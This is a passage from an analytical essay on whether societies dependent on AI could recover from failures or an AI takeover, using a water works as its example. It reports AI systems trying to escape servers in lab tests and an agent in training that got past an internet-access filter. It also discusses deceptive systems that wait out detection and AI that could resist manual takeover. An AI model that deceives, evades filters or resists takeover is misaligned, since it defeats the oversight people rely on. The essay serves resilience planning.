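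Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years in the profession.

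Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so something other than AI may explain the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. These changes may have affected the mix of patients and the doctors' pace. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. AI usually raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

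The doctors also kept practising, because they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. If the tool did make them worse within three months, they had probably become less attentive, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, rather than less skilled, and attention should recover faster than skill.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, found no decline in detection without AI. It followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 patients. Doctors who had been good at detection without AI from the start improved. Regular work without AI may have protected the doctors' skills, which would support monthly drills at the water works.

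New staff may be a bigger problem than experienced staff. An American study of over 334,000 colonoscopies found that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI devices and fell slightly at the others. But Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a concern raised in an accompanying editorial that trainees might rely on the device, which would hide their lack of skill until the device was taken away.

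Employers can influence how much people rely on automation. Kahn and colleagues compare two American missile defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. The Army favoured the automation while the Navy favoured human judgement, largely because their training and procedures differed. Accidents still happened under both approaches.

### What a record of recoveries can prove

Five successful recoveries are a small sample. Even if the next failure were of the same kind, five recoveries out of five would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to a 45% chance of not recovering, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Adding hundreds of ordinary outages would lower that limit, but most of them would be short, and short outages are a poor guide to long ones.

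Suppose half of all outages that last a day last more than two days. Two simple curves fit that fact. In one, half of the remaining outages end each day. In the other, the chance that an outage lasts longer than t days is 1/t.

| Outage lasts longer than | If half of the rest end each day | If the chance is 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 50% | 50% |
| 3 days | 25% | 33% |
| 7 days | 1.6% | 14% |
| 21 days | 0.0001% | 4.8% |

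The two curves are hard to tell apart using only a few dozen outages of up to three days. Yet a three-week outage, long enough to ruin the automated town, is about 50,000 times more likely on the second curve. An outage caused by a hostile AI might not follow either curve, since the AI would be trying to prolong it.

Survivors also write the records. No historian can describe a failure that ended her whole civilisation, so the absence of such failures from the record is partly guaranteed. The effect is weaker for smaller groups, because outsiders can record what happened. But a list of companies that still exist would omit KNP Logistics, a 158-year-old British haulage company that collapsed in 2023 after a ransomware attack, with the loss of about 700 jobs.

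Skeptics have a good answer to the point about survivors. If one in ten severe national failures were unrecoverable, a country would survive an average of nine before the fatal one, and people would remember them. But no country has come close to collapse because its software failed. This is real evidence that countries could survive their past dependence on software, though people in those countries still ran most of the pumps and drove most of the trucks.

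### Whether small failures teach or mislead

Optimists argue that each failure leaves a society better prepared. Flying is far safer than it was fifty years ago, largely because investigators study crashes, and airlines and manufacturers act on the findings. South Korea paid for better backups after losing its files. Small AI failures might prepare a society in the same way.

In *What failure looks like*, the essay behind the correlated breakdown version of the thesis, Christiano expects people to handle small failures well enough that medium-sized ones may never happen. If so, their success would leave them without a serious warning before automation reached the point where they couldn't recover from many systems failing together.

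Manheim makes a similar argument about complex technology in general. Moderate spending on safety makes failures rarer, and complexity builds up in the longer gaps between them. Suppose a company adds ten connections between its systems every year. If something breaks every two years, each failure tests at most 20 new connections. If better maintenance stretches the gap to ten years, 100 untested connections have built up by the next failure. Manheim presents this as a hypothesis that depends on several assumptions, including that weak points stay hard to find. He also accepts that computer networks are robust because their designers planned for faults.

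Misaligned AI adds a problem that aircraft don't have, because removing the systems that get caught leaves the patient ones in place. Suppose that 90 of 100 misaligned systems misbehave carelessly and the other ten wait. If small failures expose 80% of the careless systems and none of the patient ones, removing the exposed systems cuts visible misbehaviour by 80% but leaves all ten patient systems in place.

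Skeptics can answer that few systems would wait for the perfect moment. AI abilities are uneven, so some systems would overestimate their chances and fail in public, and a system that expected its developer to retrain it would have reason to try early. How much these early failures help depends on how people respond. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the world met earlier signs, such as AI systems trying to escape from their servers in laboratory tests, with "a collective shrug". It acknowledges that these signs came in the least worrying form possible, in contrived tests and only some of the time.

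Both sides could be right about different lessons. Fixing the bug that caused an outage prevents a repeat, but it also removes a reminder that the town can't manage without its software. Teaching a crew to run the plant by hand helps in later outages whatever their cause, even one nobody has seen before. So small failures protect a society from one it can't recover from mainly when they lead people to practise doing without the system.

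### What the water works would need

In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a small water company's pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. An alarm alerted the staff, who switched off the automatic equipment and ran the station by hand, so residents kept their water. The hackers had only one station and made little effort to keep it, but the incident shows that a water company can recover from a hostile takeover of its equipment when its pumps have manual controls and its staff know how to use them.

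The automated town wouldn't have to restore everything its AI did. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a civilisation can recover without rebuilding its old institutions and technologies, and the same is true of a water supply. Low pressure and a notice telling residents to boil their water would be enough for a few weeks. To get that far within three days, the staff would need:

| What staff need | Why they need it | Cost of keeping it |
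|---|---|---|
| A switch that physically cuts off the AI's computers | stops further interference | very low |
| Pressure gauges, tank markings and chlorine test kits that work without software | show the true state of the plant | low |
| Printed plans and dosing tables, with a recent date | replace files that the AI could alter | low, but someone must update them |
| Radios and a paper list of suppliers | let staff order chemicals without the AI | very low |
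| An offline computer with old control software | restores some automation later | low |
| Valves and pump starters that work by hand | let people run the plant | low if the town keeps the old ones, high if it has to add them back |
| Several weeks of chemicals, diesel and common spare parts | allow for suppliers who are also in trouble | moderate |
| A crew that runs the plant by hand every month | knows the job and can spot false readings | the largest regular cost |

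The first five items would cost less than one operator's salary in most towns. They mainly shorten D, the time needed to identify the cause, and limit k, the damage that interference can do to the repair. They are nearly useless without a crew, because nobody would know how to interpret the gauges.

If a crew costs 400,000 dollars a year (an invented figure), each resident of a town of 50,000 pays 8 dollars. In a village of 2,000, each would pay 200 dollars, and the council would be tempted not to have a crew. Twenty-five such villages could share one for the same 8 dollars per resident. This would work well for accidents, which usually hit one village at a time. But if all 25 used the same hostile model, they could all need the crew at once, and it could reach only a few of them within three days.

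## Whether societies have time to adapt

A village that wants to share a water crew with its neighbours needs time to find the money, agree on terms and train the staff, preferably while someone who has run the plant by hand can still teach them. Time to prepare also mattered in several contests between governments and the people they relied on. Egypt had seven weeks to look for new canal pilots, and Thatcher's government, after backing down to the miners in 1981, had three years to stockpile coal before facing them in 1984.

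Skeptics and defenders of the lowered-threshold thesis could agree that takeover is harder in a society with tested fallbacks, rules that require them, and spare systems from unrelated providers. Much of their dispute is about whether people will put these safeguards in place before dependence becomes too hard to reverse.

### A race between reliance and fallbacks

Suppose a country decides to give all its water works a manual fallback, which takes 24 months, and AI runs 10% of the works at the start. Nobody seems to publish growth figures for AI in water works, but the US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports that 22% did at the end of July 2026, up four percentage points since the start of the year. If AI's share of the water works grew at the same rate, it would double in about 24 months, reaching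 20% by the time the fallbacks were ready.

If reliance doubled every four months instead, AI would run 80% of the works after a year, with the fallbacks only half built. The length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled roughly every four months.

More generally, let s be the share of works that AI runs now, and s* the share at which going back becomes too costly. If reliance doubles every d months, the adaptation time is

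A = d × log₂(s*/s)

With s at 10% and s* at an invented 50%, the country has this long:

| Reliance doubles every | Share when the fallbacks are ready | Adaptation time | Time to spare for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 20% | 56 months | 32 months |
| 12 months | 40% | 28 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | over 80% | 9 months | none, the fallbacks are 15 months late |

The last column matters because governments rarely start building on the day a problem becomes visible. A government that waits until AI runs 20% of the works loses one doubling time. In the first row it would still finish with eight months to spare, but in the second it would be eight months late.

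Real adoption slows as it nears 100 percent, so no share keeps doubling for long. The threshold also differs between services, and a single town may reach it when the last operator who knows how to run the plant retires.

### Why adoption may be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for expecting slow growth. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates inventing AI methods from developing products, deciding to adopt them, and changing firms, habits and laws so that the products become useful. They argue that a breakthrough in methods does little to speed up the other steps. The productivity gains from electricity took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first power station, because factories gained little until their owners had rebuilt them around the production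 line.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, in areas such as insurance and child protection, and most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had partly relied on doctors who had spotted the sepsis first.

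Narayanan and Kapoor also think that slow adoption helps filter out misaligned systems, because a system must perform reliably in minor jobs before it is given important ones. This would catch systems that misbehave early, but a deceptive one would pass every test until it had the job it was seeking. They treat such deception as an engineering problem that AI can help solve, although they accept that researchers have already seen some of it in leading models.

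The evidence from 2026 fits slow adoption fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) put AI use at about 18% of firms at the end of 2025. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of Census data by the consultant Kent Applied, shows a rise from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% around the end of September 2026, which implies a doubling time of about 21 months. These estimates are shaky. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share hovered between 17% and 20% from December to May. If the July figure were one point lower, the doubling time since January would be 31 months instead of 24, and if it were one point higher, 20 months. But all of these doubling times are much longer than four months.

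Health care fits the theory less well. On Kent Applied's chart, AI use in health care rose from 18.1% to 27.6%, faster than in the economy as a whole. Much of that growth may be in paperwork. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only 12% of American doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

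Regulation may not slow adoption as much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Their examples include the European Union's AI Act, which puts strict requirements on high-risk uses. But in July 2026 the EU postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, and the US military was already using Claude in a war in 2026.

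They concede that regulators might act too late if adoption became very fast. As of 2025, they had seen no example of this in high-stakes work, and recommended watching the adoption rate closely.

### Use and dependence

The adoption rate is hard to track because surveys disagree widely. In one survey, 18% of firms used AI, while in another nearly 80% did. In the Richmond Fed interview *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), the economist John Haltiwanger attributes much of the gap to firm size. About 90% of American firms have fewer than 20 employees, and small firms use AI much less than large ones. The survey with the higher figure covered only about 1,000 firms and gave more weight to those with more employees.

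Weighting firms by their number of employees greatly changes the AI adoption rate, even within one survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms had 32% of all employees. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, according to a chart of Census data in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) measures payments instead, and reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September. Large organisations run most hospitals, banks and power grids, so the figures for large firms are probably a better guide to AI use in essential services than the average.

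None of these figures measures dependence, though, because a company that drafts its emails with AI could stop tomorrow. Tran notes that in a February survey, about half of the businesses that used AI appeared not to use it for any specified task. Haltiwanger reports that, among firms whose workers use AI, about 70% say it only helps people with tasks they already did, and fewer than 10% say it replaces tasks. Only 2% of all firms had cut jobs because of AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of firms in a Goldman Sachs survey used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The surveyed firms had all been through the bank's own training programme.

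Hardly anyone asks how losing AI would affect its users. An exception is a US Chamber of Commerce survey of small businesses, which Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) summarises. Among AI users, 78% said that limited access would slow their growth and 75% that it would hurt their profits. The Chamber lobbies for business, so it has a reason to publicise such answers. A firm that would lose some profit without AI is also much less dependent on it than a hospital whose patients would die.

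Adoption rates can also understate dependence on AI. The United States has about six million firms. If the one company that balances a region's power grid gave the job to AI and dismissed its controllers, the share of firms using AI would rise by less than 0.00002 percentage points, but millions of people would depend on the system.

### Using the time well

Slow adoption gives people time to adapt, but somebody still has to build the fallbacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which abilities AI has and how widely they have spread. Society can make a harmful use less likely (avoidance), stop that use from causing harm (defence) or limit the damage afterwards (remedy).

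One of their examples is loss of control to AI decision-makers. Avoidance might mean restricting automation in high-stakes jobs until systems have proved trustworthy, and defence might mean audits and protection for whistleblowers. As a remedy, they suggest agencies could remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions, much as competition authorities act against companies. This would work only if the agencies could still enforce their decisions. People can't remedy a takeover afterwards, so they have to rely almost entirely on avoidance and defence.

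To adapt, a society also has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out, check whether it worked, and then repeat the process. With smoking, this took decades after the harm was widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some of the damage may be permanent.

In a 2026 essay, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for spreading defences across society instead of relying on control of the models. Restricting access to powerful AI creates a single chokepoint, and they think it delays the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because open models are close behind. Stronger hospitals, power grids and government agencies would help wherever an attack came from. Their main example is cybersecurity, where software companies responded to worms and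 other new attacks with better testing, faster fixes and rewards for people who report flaws.

This fits the lowered-threshold thesis well, since a manual crew protects a water works against accidents, human hackers and hostile AI. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have a poor record of paying for such defences, and that the transition won't go smoothly by default. In their guide, they note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology because institutions are slow to change. That slowness delays the adoption of AI, but it could also delay the fallbacks, and a town can buy an AI system without waiting for its government to agree on a rule.

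In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson is more confident about problems that develop gradually. He argues that people will understand them much better once they begin, and will have powerful AI to help. He expressly excludes AI takeover, because by the time that risk is apparent it may be too late to respond, and capable systems will be working against the response. The lowered-threshold thesis involves both kinds of problem. Dependence builds up gradually and visibly, so people could deal with it as it emerges, but a system may exploit it without warning. Davidson's argument is therefore a good reason to expect that people could limit dependence in time, provided they see a reason to do so before any system attempts a takeover.

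### Too useful to remove

MIRI's essay on handing over the keys argues that people will not use the time they have. While systems are too weak to threaten humanity, a shutdown seems premature. Later systems may be strong enough, but experts will disagree about whether they are, and by then lives will depend on them. In the essay's example, a hospital that saves 100 people a week installs AI and then saves 200. Removing the AI would then look like letting 100 patients die every week, even though it would only return the hospital to a result everyone recently accepted.

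The essay's historical example is from 1931, when Thomas Edison died and the US government briefly considered cutting off all electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would waste tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and President Hoover asked people to dim their lights for one minute instead.

The tribute to Edison would have saved nobody, so it was sensible to refuse it over even a small risk to life. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of what people would accept to avert a disaster, and MIRI's essay acknowledges that a real threat is a stronger motive. But the episode does make slow adoption less reassuring. Edison's first power station had opened almost 50 years earlier, which gave the country far more time to adapt than any row of the table above, and it still could not safely turn off its electricity for two minutes.

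The hospital example also shows how growing usefulness raises the standard of proof. Let p be the chance that a system is hostile, H the number of people it would kill if it were, c the lives lost for each week without it, and w the number of weeks needed to replace it. Removing it saves lives on average if

p × H > c × w

Suppose a hostile system would kill 50,000 people, and that replacing it takes ten weeks. If the system saves 100 extra lives a week, removing it leads to 1,000 deaths and is worthwhile once p, the probability that the system is hostile, exceeds 2%. If a better version saves 400 extra lives a week, p has to exceed 8%. A fallback that preserves three-quarters of that benefit lowers the threshold to 2% again. Fallbacks therefore let officials act on weaker evidence, which is useful if experts can't agree.

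Aviation regulators acted on that sort of evidence when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019, within days of its second crash and before investigators had established the cause. Fewer than 400 were in service, so airlines could do most of their flying with other aircraft.

Japan also went backwards with a technology it relied on heavily, although MIRI writes in its essay that "it's never acceptable to go backwards". Nuclear power supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and by May 2012 the country had shut down every reactor. Its power companies burned more imported fuel, partly in old power stations they still had, and people used less electricity. But Japan did this after a highly visible disaster. Before any such disaster, MIRI's prediction that people would delay and argue seems quite plausible.

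### Capability and forecasts

The four-month doubling time describes what AI can do, not how much people use it. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes successfully in half of its attempts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this task length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR warns that its current tests can't reliably measure task lengths beyond 16 hours.

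The number of water companies using AI doesn't double each time the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. A system that completes a long task only half the time is far too unreliable to dose chlorine, and a company still has to buy it, connect it and satisfy insurers. Capability does affect adoption, though, because companies are more likely to buy AI that works well. It also determines when a misaligned system would become dangerous to a society that already depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that obstacles outside the AI will remain even if AI learns to improve itself, but they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong in that case.

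Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will match people at most work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports median dates of 2050 from experts and 2047 from people with outstanding forecasting records for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both medians assume that AI meeting this demanding definition arrives before 2100. In July, the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system, defined differently, was October 2032. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its successor without human involvement.

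The later dates may be too late, since the Forecasting Research Institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Clark's company sells AI, which gives him some reason to expect a lot from it. Forecasts of self-sufficient AI are about as far apart as these, and none of these dates is an estimate of when a country will become unable to do without AI.

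A town can plan without settling the disagreement, and it may never start if it waits for the forecasters to agree. If it starts a 24-month fallback programme in December 2026, it will finish in December 2028. That would be about two decades early if the experts are right, and only just in time if Clark is right.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

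On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI also said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

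Skeptics can take some encouragement from this. Two companies in a fierce race gave up time and money, without a court order, because of incidents that had harmed few people. But they were interrupting their own projects, and no essential public service had to go without AI. The pauses therefore show that developers will sometimes stop before a disaster, but they are no evidence that a hospital could stop using AI.

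The pauses also gave societies little time to adapt. Two weeks is about 2% of a 24-month fallback programme. Customers could also keep installing existing models during a pause, so a pause in training delays more capable systems but doesn't necessarily slow the growth of dependence. A longer pause would help with dependence only if people used it to build fallbacks.

### What to measure

Surveys of AI use can't show whether adaptation is keeping pace with dependence. More useful measurements would come from essential services themselves:

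| What to measure | Adaptation is keeping pace if |
|---|---|
| Restoration time in an unannounced drill | it stays well below the endurance time |
| Share of AI-run services that passed a drill in the past year | it is high and not falling |
| Staff who ran the service by hand in the past year | there are enough to cover every shift |
| Cost of one planned day without AI | it doesn't rise from year to year |
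| Largest share of a sector that runs on one model lineage | the fallbacks could cover all of it at once |
| Time from the first sign of trouble to a decision | it leaves enough of the endurance time for repairs |

The total number of fallbacks can be misleading. Suppose that each year 60 of a country's 1,000 water works switch to being run by AI, while 40 AI-run works pass their first fallback drill. After five years the government can truthfully announce that 200 works have a tested fallback. But another 100 AI-run works don't have one, and that group is growing by 20 a year.

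Staff might restore service in one day during a drill in which the AI hands over the controls on request and has kept the tanks full, but that would be weak evidence of how long they would need if the AI resisted. A more demanding drill would cut off the AI's computers without notice, start with the tanks half empty and give the staff only gauges and paper plans that the AI can't alter.
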